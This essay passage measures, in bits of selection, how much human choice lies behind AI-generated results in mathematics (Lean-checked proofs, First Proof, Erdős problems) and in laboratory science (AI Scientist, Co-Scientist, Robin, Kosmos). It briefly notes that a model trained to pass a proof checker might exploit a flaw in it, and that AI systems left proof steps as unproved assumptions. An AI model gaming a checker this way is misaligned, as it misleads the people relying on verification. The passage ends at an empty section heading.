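Many of these solutions came from OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which announced results from an internal model on 6 October. This time, the company also published how many problems the model had tried. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) gives the number as about 4,000 and says the 722 papers were organised into 372 groups of results. That is about 9.3 groups per 100 problems tried, which corresponds to 3.4 bits of selection.

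The rate depends on what counts as a success. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Counting only full solutions gives about 234 of the 4,000 problems tried, or 5.9%. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the 372, or about 156, which is 3.9% of the problems tried. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

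OpenAI also filled in some of Tao's other blanks. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, relays the company's statement that most results came from one prompt to one agent. If so, few of them were the best of many attempts at the same problem. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, but this average excludes the roughly 3,600 problems without a result. If each of those used as much, the computing per result would be equivalent to about 32 hours. The best-known result, that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a large part of the region where it might have had them, did not come from the standard procedure.

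Human guidance is harder to judge, because OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs. A prompt might only state the problem, or it might include a good idea for solving it. Still, knowing that the model attempted 4,000 problems is much more useful than knowing only that the results are "a selection of ten results", because readers can see that it produced nothing publishable for about nine problems in ten.

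### First Proof with and without supervision

A drawback of open problems is that nobody knows which of them can be solved. First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, instead uses questions that its contributors encountered in their own work and have answered but not yet published. Each question therefore has a correct proof that a model can't have read. The project's first two rounds, both in 2026, differed mainly in who ran the models and who judged the results.

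In February the organisers published ten problems and let anyone work on them for a week. Teams ran their own systems and chose what to submit. Nobody verified that the systems had worked alone, and mathematicians discussed the proofs informally instead of grading them. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) later described this round as an experiment that helped them design a proper benchmark.

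OpenAI took part with an internal model. It disclosed in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that some entries were the best of a few attempts, chosen by human judgment, and that staff had given the model some hints about strategy. If "a few" means three to five, the choice added at most 1.6 to 2.3 bits of information to each of these entries, not counting the hints. That is a small amount, but supplying it required someone who could tell a promising proof from a flawed one. The organisers had tested publicly available models before the round. According to The Sociable, the models confidently offered proofs of all ten problems but only two were correct, so an expert reader was needed to identify them.

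For the second round, between March and June, the organisers collected ten new problems and ran every system themselves. Each system received the problems once and had 24 hours, with no further human input. The organisers then labelled the proofs with random animal names and sent each one to two or three expert referees, about 30 people in all. A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

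| System | Proofs submitted | Passed | Total cost | Cost per passing proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 9 | 6 | $3,186 | $531 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 10 | 5 | $4,799 | $960 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 10 | 5 | $117 | $23 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 10 | 1 | $1,014 | $1,014 |

Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing proof. This figure, the one people usually quote, takes the best of four systems on each problem. Of the 39 individual proofs, 17 passed, which is 44%, or 1.2 bits. Someone who ran all four systems would have had a correct proof for seven problems, but would have needed the referees to identify the correct proofs.

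Running four systems helped less than four independent attempts would have. If each proof had an independent 44% chance of passing, about nine problems in ten would have had at least one success. But three of the systems relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, and these three tended to succeed or fail on the same problems. All three passed on problems 1, 2, 7 and 9, while no system passed on problems 4, 8 and 10. Similarly, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, further attempts mostly gave the same result as the first.

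The organisers' choice of problems both raised and lowered the success rate. They wanted problems with proofs of at most eight pages, which excluded the hardest mathematics. They also tried each candidate on several models for up to 30 minutes and dropped two for which a model had found a shortcut through existing papers. None of those models solved any of the ten remaining problems. The 44% is therefore a success rate on problems that are known to be solvable but that models with somewhat less ability or time had failed to solve.

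The referees also found overlap with earlier work, which is the last item on Tao's list. Problem 2 resembled a theorem that Richard Schwartz, who contributed the problem, had published in 2025. Three systems solved it by adapting his proof. One of them followed the proof line by line in places, even using the same labels, without citing him. All three passed because the organisers had ruled that missing citations alone could not fail a correct proof. On Problem 5, by contrast, ProofCouncil found a new approach to a question about random heat flow and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result than the human solution had.

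### ProofCouncil on mathematicians' own problems

ProofCouncil (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) does much of its selection internally. An author model writes and revises a proof, and a critic model looks for mistakes. When the critic accepts a draft, a second critic that hasn't seen the earlier discussion has to accept it too. On First Proof's problem 10, the first critic accepted seven versions and the second rejected all of them. The referees also judged the proof incomplete.

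The critics also made mistakes. One accepted a proof of problem 8 that relied on a claim its sources did not support. On problem 3, the critic rejected every version, but ProofCouncil submitted the last one anyway and the referees passed it. If the team had submitted only proofs the critics accepted, ProofCouncil would have had one fewer success.

Before the competition, the team had asked everyone in the mathematics department at ETH Zurich for open problems they would like an AI to try. Members of the department and a few researchers elsewhere supplied 30 problems. The team added three Erdős problems and ran ProofCouncil on all 33, at about $213 each. It then asked the people who had supplied the 30 problems to judge the answers.

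| Verdict | Problems |
|---|---|
| Complete solution | 5 |
| Possibly complete, still being checked | 2 |
| Useful partial progress | 8 |
| No errors, but little progress | 4 |
| Solved an easier problem by mistake | 2 |
| No reply yet | 9 |

Five complete solutions out of 21 replies is 24%, or 2.1 bits. This rate is uncertain because nine replies are missing, and researchers may have answered sooner when they received something good. The rate would be 17% (5 in 30) if none of those nine outputs or the two unfinished cases is a complete solution, and 53% (16 in 30) if all of them are. At the current count, a complete solution cost roughly $1,300, not counting the time of the people who read the answers.

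There are other reasons for caution. The team fixed bugs and changed prompts between runs in response to earlier results, so the 30 problems were partly development material rather than a held-out test. Three problems in one run hit technical errors. One problem came from an author of the paper, though three outside experts judged its solution. The team has not published the solutions because they belong to the researchers who posed the problems, so readers can't judge how hard the problems were.

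Still, these are the problems a working mathematician would bring to a model, and the success rate is far higher than on Bloom's list. GPT-5.5 resolved none of the 68 conjectures in *FrontierMath Erdős*, while an agent built mainly on its Pro version fully solved at least five of the 30 problems from researchers. The agent was more elaborate and didn't have to write its proofs in Lean, which explains some of the gap. The problems probably explain much of the rest, because Bloom looked for questions that had resisted experts for decades, while the researchers in Zurich sent in whatever they hoped to see solved.

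## What is left for people to choose when a computer checks the proof?

When a model writes its proofs in Lean, the computer checks them, so nobody has to read them to find the correct ones. A person or program still chooses the problem, the formal statement, the approach, which results to announce and how to explain them. In 2026 models began to make some of these choices too.

### Why the number of attempts stops mattering

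Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, checks every step of a proof against a fixed set of logical rules. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out that if the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the axioms no matter how anyone found the proof. In most research, how a result was found does matter. If a scientist tests 1,000 useless drugs at the usual 5% threshold, about 50 will appear to work, so readers need to know about all 1,000 tests.

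Readers of a Lean-checked proof can ignore the number of attempts only if the checker never accepts a wrong proof. A checker that accepted one wrong proof in a million would be reliable enough for a mathematician who makes ten attempts, but a system that wrote a million wrong proofs would have a 63% chance of getting at least one accepted. A model trained to pass the check might find the flaw much sooner.

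In November 2026 volunteers had to rule this out for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked with the company's model Claude to prove it, and he released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later, after several independently written checkers had accepted it. Two of those checkers have been formally proved never to accept a false proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one checker finished in about 28 minutes. A person reading one line per second would need about 4,700 hours to read the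 proof.

A human-written proof shows how much work the computer check saved. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, which went online the same day. Masullo wrote it without AI, and the mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours of its appearance, several people had reported problems they found with the help of AI models.

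### Twenty lines that a person has to read

Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London posted four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove the theorem as stated? Does it exploit a bug in the kernel? Programs can check the last three, but the first needs someone who understands both the mathematics and the code.

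For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had already done this work. The formal statement was part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, before Alpöge used it. His release also covers a generalised version for related functions called Dirichlet L-functions, and those statements were new. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes clause by clause through all the statements, which take up a little over twenty lines. Some Dirichlet L-functions have zeros on the edge of the region the hypothesis covers. The formal statement leaves these out only because it uses "less than", and it would be false with "less than or equal to".

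Reading twenty lines out of 17 million is little work, but a mistake in those lines can change what the computer has proved. OpenAI's September proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid came with about 230,000 lines of Lean. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, people disputed whether the formal statement matched the informal one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, whose paper Torres summarises, found a different mismatch, between the Lean proof and the written proof. Lean checks only the Lean proof, so anyone who wants to rely on the written one has to check it separately.

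### Erdős problem 728

Sometimes nobody knows which statement to formalise. Erdős problem 728 asks how large a + b − n can be if a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. Taken literally, this is trivial, because if a = n, the two products are equal and a + b − n is b, which can be as large as anyone likes. Erdős presumably wanted to exclude such cases, but the wording on Bloom's website didn't make clear how.

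*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes how the problem was solved. On 4 January 2026, Kevin Barreto announced a proof of one version of it. Aristotle, a system made by the company Harmonic, had turned an informal argument from GPT-5.2 Pro into a Lean proof. People on the website's forum discussed what Erdős had meant and decided that this was only a partial result. The next day, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether it could upgrade its argument to the version they had settled on. It replied that it could, and on 6 January Aristotle produced a second Lean proof. This proof shows that, for infinitely many n, the gap can be about any fixed multiple of log n, even when a and b both stay well below n.

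Lean had accepted both outputs, but the forum counted only the second as a solution. Choosing one of two outputs provides at most one bit of information. The forum's members also worked out which theorem was worth proving, and the model then received a better question.

Barreto explained that no human had supplied a mathematical observation for the second output to build on. People had believed for a while that someone had, which would have meant that the AI systems had not solved the problem by themselves. Tao vouched that the result was autonomous, and the forum accepted this. That description seems fair for the proof but is less fair for the theorem, because the systems proved the intended version only after people had agreed on what it was.

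People also did most of the work after the proof. The forum member KoishiChan, who had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved first, searched the literature and found none. Sothanaphan turned the Lean code into a readable paper, using ChatGPT to write much of the text and checking it by hand. He also extracted a general theorem that covers two more Erdős problems, which AI had solved in the week after the proof. Lean had established that the proof was correct, but it took a specialist to see how close it was to existing work. Carl Pomerance, who had worked on similar questions, said that he could reach much the same result by modifying his own earlier argument, and then did so.

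### A program that looks for its own problems

A person brought problem 728 to the model, whereas AutoMath, a program written by Jeremy Kalfus, directs AI agents to search for open problems. It then queues the promising ones, picks one or more to attempt, and sends any apparent solution to separate verification and audit stages. *An Automated Proof That $R(B_8, B_{10}) = 37$* (Kalfus and Lidický, 2026) reports a theorem that AutoMath found this way.

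The theorem is about networks of points in which some pairs are joined and others are not. A "book" is a set of triangles that all share one edge. The question was how many points a network needs before it must contain either a book of eight triangles made of joined pairs or a book of ten triangles made of unjoined pairs. Earlier work had narrowed the answer to 37 or 38. AutoMath chose the problem and, in about 30 minutes, found the main argument that the answer is 37.

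Counting triangles shows that any 37-point network without either book would have to be extremely regular, with every point joined to exactly 18 others. An eigenvalue calculation then shows that no network with the required pattern exists.

AutoMath failed to put this into Lean, and other AI systems also failed at first. They often proved the second step and left the first as an assumption. Lean accepts such a file because it is a valid proof of a weaker theorem, that if the network is regular in this way, it cannot exist. People had to notice that the first step had not been proved. GPT-5.5 Pro eventually produced a complete version, for which Kalfus and Lidický also thank a colleague, Konstantin Slutsky.

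Kalfus and Lidický argue that AutoMath can run without a person choosing each problem or steering each proof, but that someone must still check the final claim. They also wrote the published version of the argument. They don't report how many other problems AutoMath tried, although the program keeps a registry of its attempts.

The run is good evidence that a program can find an open problem it is able to solve, and a gap of one between two known bounds is a sensible target for such a search. The run is much weaker evidence that a program can find a problem worth solving, since a person could make a similar choice without much judgement by searching published tables for small gaps.

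### Local smoothing and minimum spanning trees

People have disclosed less about the choices behind some far more important results. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The result implies two other central conjectures of analysis, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, which made it an excellent target. The models found the proof on 18 October and put it into Lean the next day, and OpenAI published both versions on 26 October. OpenAI also released *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) that month.

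These dates show how quickly a proof can now be checked, but not how much selection came before the check. To judge that, a reader would need to know how many other conjectures the models had tried, how many times they had been run on this one, and whether the prompt contained an approach or only the problem. OpenAI had reported the first of these numbers, about 4,000 attempted problems, for its large release earlier that month.

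Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song were more explicit about who had the ideas. On 23 November they posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. "Linear time" means that the number of steps grows in proportion to the size of the network. Computer scientists already had a linear-time algorithm that made random choices, but for decades they had not known whether one could work without them.

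Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) quotes the three researchers as saying that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (GPT-6.2 Astra) "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The researchers verified, simplified and clarified the result.

This statement rules out much human contribution to the ideas, but it is compatible with a lot of human selection. Someone who reads 99 wrong algorithms, replies "try again" each time and keeps the hundredth has hardly intervened intellectually, yet has supplied 6.6 bits of selection and needed expertise to do it. The same statement would describe someone who asked once and got the right answer. The researchers' checking also differed from reading the twenty lines of a formal statement, because they had to follow the argument.

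### What Alpöge and Claude each did

Alpöge announced the Riemann proof in a four-page note, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge writes that he had Claude and himself combine two quite different ideas from a simpler "toy" problem, and that he guided them to the right setting for the real one. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

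He gives one example. Mathematicians proved a version of the hypothesis long ago for a different kind of number system, using polynomials that have the same zero many times over. Ordinary whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. Claude proposed to imitate it with a chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn functions with one type of symmetry into functions with another. To study the primes up to X, Claude suggested a surprisingly long chain of about √X lifts, so a sum over the primes up to a million would need about 1,000.

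In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, the AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) concludes that AI could not have proved the hypothesis on its own. He stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months and did not simply type in a request to solve it. That description is accurate, but it doesn't show that the guidance was necessary. Nobody has run the replacement test, in which the same model works on the same problem with a different mathematician or with none.

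The closest thing to such a test is an earlier failure. Anthropic had reported that Claude could not resolve the hypothesis when asked to, but unintentionally produced a different result about the zeta function in the attempt. The paper on that result, which lists Claude as its author, credits Jarred Sumner with posing the problem and guiding the investigation. So Claude did not prove the hypothesis when a different person guided it. This fits Marcus's view only loosely, because more than the guide may have changed between the two attempts. Alpöge's timeline of the proof begins with a related result that OpenAI announced on 6 October.

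The byproduct also shows how much depends on choosing what to announce. The attempt failed if its goal was the Riemann hypothesis, but it also produced a new theorem about the zeta function, which could be announced as a success. A reader who saw only that announcement would not know there was a failed attempt to count.

Alpöge's timeline, which runs to 16 November, lists advances, so it doesn't show how many approaches failed. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, notes that Alpöge describes repeated attempts with Claude. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that he has not disclosed how much of Anthropic's computing power he used. His choice of approach can't be measured in bits either. If Claude would have found the right setting once in 1,000 tries without him, his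 guidance was worth about ten bits, but the real figure could be two or 40.

The amount of selection in choosing the problem is easier to bound. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that after earlier successes one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. The Riemann hypothesis was different, because for decades it had been the problem people most often named in advance as a warning sign. Even if solving any of the Millennium Prize Problems would have made the same headlines, only six were unsolved at the start of 2026, so picking one adds at most 2.6 bits of selection.

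### Is solving the problem the point?

In September 2026, two months before the Riemann proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected to AI companies using famous problems as a benchmark. They argued that this harms mathematics because solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding it.

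Lean makes this problem worse in one respect. The mathematician who had four sound proofs among 100 attempts could publish the one they liked best, perhaps because it was the clearest, but Lean accepts all four equally. If passing the check is the only requirement, nothing favours a proof that people can follow. The Riemann proof is an extreme case. According to Maier, volunteers counted about 819,000 theorems and lemmas in the code and no comments. A prose version that Alpöge drafted with Claude ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he decided not to publish it. He has written that he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

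A proved theorem remains true no matter who chose it or whether anyone understands the proof, which is the obvious reply to the medallists. Maier notes that thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and these no longer depend on an unproved conjecture. Within two days, volunteers had combined the new proof with existing Lean code to prove Robin's inequality, a statement about the divisors of whole numbers, and they didn't need to understand the new proof to do so. The spanning-tree algorithm was also soon useful to others, since *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* cited it before the end of the month.

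This reply works best when people were unsure of the answer or needed an algorithm. It is weaker for the Riemann hypothesis, because almost nobody thought it was false. Pagel calls its truth almost the least interesting thing about the proof, and expects the real value to be in new connections between areas of mathematics that nobody has yet found in the code. The medallists agree with her on this, and the 17 million lines are a reason to take their complaint seriously. But their complaint is about stopping too early, and a correct proof that nobody understands is still a much better starting point than no proof.

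The mathematician Michael Rubinstein used Claude, Codex and Gemini to write a guide to the proof for the original zeta function. The guide had reached 265 pages by 22 November. Rubinstein (2026) explains in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the hypothesis reduces to thirteen statements in classical terms, none of which the guide yet proves in full. No checker can decide whether those are the right thirteen, because that depends on what helps other mathematicians understand the argument.

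## How much selection lies behind AI results in the natural and computational sciences?

Lean can check 100 proofs overnight, so a mathematician can keep whichever ones pass. A biologist with 100 candidate drugs can rarely test them all, and has to pick a few before knowing which ones work. Computer scientists face a milder version of this problem when each experiment takes days of computing.

Selection therefore happens twice, first when someone decides which candidates to test and again when the experiment shows which of those work. If five of 30 drugs go to the laboratory and three of them kill cancer cells, choosing the five takes log₂(30/5), or 2.6 bits. The three successes don't show that the choice was good, because nobody knows how the other 25 drugs would have done. To find out, the laboratory would also have to test a few drugs picked at random. One reason to doubt such choices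 is that in Si's study of research ideas, reviewers' scores before an experiment barely predicted the scores after it.

### The AI Scientist's accepted paper

The AI Scientist, which the company Sakana AI developed with several universities, proposes ideas in machine learning, writes and runs the code, and writes a paper about the results. In 2025 its developers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. One scored high enough to be accepted, and the developers withdrew it, as they had agreed with the organisers beforehand.

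*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes the choices behind the three papers. The system generated about 20 ideas from the workshop's theme. The researchers then changed the prompt to ask for practical applications, in areas such as agriculture and public health, and got about 20 more. They chose three ideas, ran the whole system several times on each, and picked the best manuscript for each idea.

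| Stage | Candidates | Kept | Who chose | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | about 40 | 3 | Researchers | 3.7 |
| Manuscripts for each idea | several, number not given | 1 | Researchers | unknown |
| Submitted papers | 3 | 1 | Workshop reviewers | 1.6 |

If the researchers had two manuscripts to choose from for each idea, that choice added at most one bit, bringing their total to about 4.7 bits. If they had ten, it added at most 3.3 bits, bringing the total to about 7.1. One in 40 isn't the system's success rate either, because 37 of the 40 ideas never reached an experiment. Yamada and colleagues wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one paper that passed peer review, and left for later how often it could do so.

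They argue that people only managed the process, because nobody edited the code, results or text of the chosen papers. They compare their role to that of a professor who decides which students' work is ready to submit. The comparison is good, but that decision is a substantial part of a professor's job. They also point out that they could have skipped the final choice by sending every manuscript to peer review. Running all 40 ideas five times each would have produced 200 manuscripts for a workshop that reviewed 43 papers, and the reviewers would have had to do the selection instead.

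This review was also not very hard to pass. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so three typical papers would have had a 97% chance of at least one acceptance. The accepted paper reported a negative result, the kind the workshop had asked for. When the developers inspected its code, they found that about 57% of the data overlapped between the training and test sets, a problem that someone reading only the paper could hardly have noticed.

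Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe the selection slightly differently in the *Nature* version, *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*. They write that they "manually filtered the most promising outputs at each stage" and list three criteria: whether the idea fitted the workshop, whether the code ran and correctly implemented the idea, and whether the formatting was right. The earlier paper described carefully inspecting each manuscript for coherence and scientific quality. This difference matters for the replacement test because a program could check formatting and catch code that crashes, but judging scientific quality takes an expert or a very good model.

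The team could easily have tested how much the human choice added by also submitting three manuscripts picked by its Automated Reviewer, a model that scores papers. The Automated Reviewer predicted conference decisions on papers from 2025 with 66% balanced accuracy, where guessing gives about 50%. Human reviewers had reached the same 66% in an experiment at an earlier conference.

Sakana AI accurately describes the submissions as unedited and fully AI-generated. UBC Science's *New AI scientist conducts its own research* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the system can carry out research from beginning to end "all without the assistance of humans". That is true of a single run, but not of the process that led to the three submissions. Lists of what such systems automate can easily obscure this difference. *The more you automate, the less you see* compares seven systems on four stages: generating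 hypotheses, running experiments, writing papers and peer review. A system could automate all four and still need a person to decide which outputs go from one stage to the next.

### Leukaemia drugs from Google's AI co-scientist

Google's AI co-scientist is a group of Gemini-based agents that generate hypotheses and rank them in a tournament. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, gave it a list of 2,300 approved drugs and asked which might treat any of 34 types of cancer. They then tested its suggestions for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, in the laboratory. They also asked it for leukaemia drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence, and for new ways to treat liver fibrosis (scarring of the liver).

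| Test | Candidates shown to experts | Chosen for the laboratory | Worked | Bits added by the experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia drugs | 30 | 5 | 3 | 2.6 |
| Leukaemia drugs without earlier evidence | not given | 3 | 1 | unknown |
| Targets for liver fibrosis | not given | 3 | 2 | unknown |

In the first test, the system probably did more of the selection than the oncologists. If the 30 drugs came from the full list of 2,300, its ranking accounts for up to 6.3 bits. The oncologists used their knowledge to choose five drugs, looking for ones that act on several of the processes behind relapse and resistance to treatment rather than taking the top five. It is unclear whether getting three successes required that knowledge, because the laboratory tested none of the drugs they rejected. Many drugs harm cells in a dish at a high enough dose, so three out of five might not be far above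 what a random choice would give.

Some of the selection also came from earlier published research. Binimetinib, the most potent of the three, had already been through a phase II trial in leukaemia patients, with limited success. The co-scientist's new suggestion was to use it earlier in treatment.

Gottweis and colleagues say the second test was whether the system could propose new drugs "without oversight", but experts still reviewed the list and selected "the top three". The experts added no bits if these were the three highest-ranked drugs, and up to 3.3 bits if they chose freely from a list of 30.

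The drug that worked, KIRA6, also shows how much can depend on which measurement people quote. A concentration of 10 nanomolar was enough to halve the growth of one line of leukaemia cells, compared with 180 nanomolar for a line of non-leukaemia cells. This 18-fold gap is encouraging, since a useful drug should harm cancer cells at doses that spare others. But Gottweis and colleagues also tested three other leukaemia lines. One of them, NOMO-1, was only slightly more sensitive than the non-leukaemia cells, and the other two needed about five and ten times as much of the drug as those cells did. The paper reports all four results, so readers can see that the 18-fold gap is the best of them.

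In another test, microbiologists asked the co-scientist how certain pieces of DNA that carry resistance genes spread between species of bacteria. They had already found the answer but not yet published it. The system's top-ranked hypothesis matched theirs, so nobody had to search its list for the right one. But the microbiologists chose the question, and they knew it had an answer that a laboratory could confirm.

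### Robin's search for an eye drug

In other systems, a model has chosen what to test in the laboratory. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave their system of agents only the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin proposed ten possible mechanisms, each with a laboratory test, and a model compared them in pairs. The winning proposal was to help cells behind the retina clear away debris. Choosing it from the ten took 3.3 bits of selection, all of which came from the model.

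Robin then proposed 30 existing treatments and ranked them in the same way, and the researchers tested the top five. Choosing five from 30 is 2.6 bits of selection, the same amount that the oncologists supplied for the co-scientist, but here it came from the model's ranking. One of the five, Y-27632, helped the cells clear debris, but a paper that Robin found in its literature search had already reported this effect. Robin used the results to propose more drugs, and the researchers tested ten of them. Ghareeb and colleagues don't say how many drugs Robin proposed this time, or who picked the ten.

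The best of the ten was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma. The experimental results determined this choice, and choosing one drug from ten took up to 3.3 bits. Luck may have helped ripasudil come first, and a new experiment on it alone would be the held-out test. In an update to *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2026), the developers report that the version published in *Nature* includes validation in primary human cells, which are taken directly from people.

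The choice of analysis mattered at least as much as the choice of drug. Ripasudil increased the clearing of debris 7.5-fold in Robin's analysis and 1.75-fold in a human analysis. Both results suggest the drug works, but a reader who saw only the larger number would expect a far stronger effect.

People also made choices that don't appear in any count of candidates. They tested with fluorescent beads instead of the retinal material Robin had suggested, because beads were easier to get. Experts wrote the prompts for the data analysis, and Ghareeb and colleagues say the analysis relied heavily on those prompts. The cycle of proposals and tests continues until a person is satisfied with a candidate, which means it always ends in a success, so any success rate has to account for the number of rounds. Robin also generated hypotheses for ten other diseases, and laboratory results for those would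 show whether this disease was a lucky choice.

The claims about Robin became narrower before publication. The 2025 paper said that Robin automated "the key intellectual steps of the scientific process" and had identified a novel treatment. The abstract of the *Nature* version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it’s happening)* (2026), claims only that Robin automates hypothesis generation and data analysis, and describes the drugs as promising candidates. Nature Asia (2026) reports that the teams behind both Robin and the co-scientist expect a scientist always to be in the loop.

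### Kosmos and the cost of reading

Some of Robin's developers went on to build Kosmos, which looks for discoveries in data that scientists have already collected. Nobody has to run a new experiment for each idea, so the main effort is reading its output. In a run of up to 12 hours, Kosmos reads about 1,500 papers, writes about 42,000 lines of code and produces three or four reports with about 25 claims each.

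In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked scientists to check 102 statements from three reports. The scientists found 79.4% of the statements accurate overall, including 85.5% of those based on data analysis, 82.1% of those from the literature, and 57.9% of those that interpreted the results. These percentages are consistent with 11 correct interpretations out of 19, so the last figure is very imprecise.

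Rejecting the false statements takes only 0.3 bits of selection per statement kept, or 0.8 for interpretations. Finding a claim worth pursuing takes many more. Choosing the single best of the 75 to 100 claims from one run takes 6.2 to 6.6 bits by the naming count. Mitchener and colleagues say that this step takes experts a lot of time, and that no automated method can reliably tell whether a claim is accurate, new and significant. They also found that Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones.

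The Kosmos paper presents seven discoveries, three of which reproduce findings that human scientists had already made. It doesn't give the number of runs the seven came from. For three of the seven, preliminary runs had produced different results depending on how people prepared the data, and the paper doesn't show those runs. The missing runs matter because Kosmos may reach different conclusions each time it runs on the same data. A team that tried three ways of preparing the data and kept the most interesting result would have contributed as much as 1.6 bits of selection before anyone read a claim.

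For one discovery, about how proteins change as Alzheimer's disease progresses, people did more than select. They let Kosmos run for 35 cycles but preferred the report it had written after eight. They then wrote new titles and summaries based on the earlier report, and had Kosmos produce a final version from these and the work of all 35 cycles. Kosmos still did the analysis, and five repeat analyses supported its main claim, but people chose which account of the data the final report would give.

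### What the GPT-5 case studies can show

In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025) published 13 accounts of work with OpenAI's model in fields from mathematics to immunology. They wanted to show where it saved time and where it fell short, and one account is subtitled "a cautionary tale". They also warn that results may depend on fine details of the prompts and be hard to reproduce. The collection is good evidence of what GPT-5 could do with an expert's help in 2025, but not of how often scientists should expect it to be useful.

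Sébastien Bubeck's own account comes closest to giving the total number of attempts. He gave GPT-5 Pro the first version of a recent paper on gradient descent, a method of finding the lowest point of a function by repeatedly stepping downhill, and asked it to improve the result. That version proved that progress slows down smoothly for step sizes up to 1/L, where L describes how sharply the slope can change. In under 18 minutes, GPT-5 Pro produced a correct proof for step sizes up to 1.5/L. The paper's second version, which Bubeck did not give the model, raised the limit to 1.75/L, the best possible.

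Bubeck writes that this was the first attempt at such an experiment and that no other paper was tried. So the success was not picked from among failed attempts, though one success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 100%. Bubeck also chose a paper whose result was known to be improvable, which a researcher would not know about an ordinary paper.

A collection of reports about first attempts can mislead readers even if every report is true. Suppose 100 scientists each try a model once, it helps 13 of them, and only those 13 write about it. All 13 can truthfully say that it worked the first time. To rule out this kind of selection, readers would need to know how many scientists tried GPT-5 and had nothing to report.

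Alex Lupsasca reports asking GPT-5 Pro for the symmetries of an equation that describes waves around a rotating black hole. After five minutes, it answered wrongly that there were none beyond trivial ones. Lupsasca started again with the simpler equation for empty space, which the model solved, and then repeated the original question. This time it found the right answer in 18 minutes.

Keeping one of two answers is one bit of selection, but Lupsasca also suggested trying the easier problem first, which required knowledge of the subject. Lupsasca had already derived the symmetries and so knew the first answer was wrong. Someone who didn't know this might have believed the answer and stopped there.

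The immunologist Derya Unutmaz also tested a model on a result that was already known. GPT-5 Pro predicted that briefly treating immune cells with a sugar-like molecule, while turning them into a cancer therapy, would make them better at killing cancer cells. Unutmaz's laboratory had already confirmed this but not published it. The microbiologists who tested Google's co-scientist did the same. As in First Proof, unpublished results make a good test, and here the test is also cheap because the laboratory has already paid for the experiment. But in new research, someone has to decide which of the model's predictions are worth testing in an experiment, and these tests don't include that decision.

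### Eleven algorithms, eleven improvements

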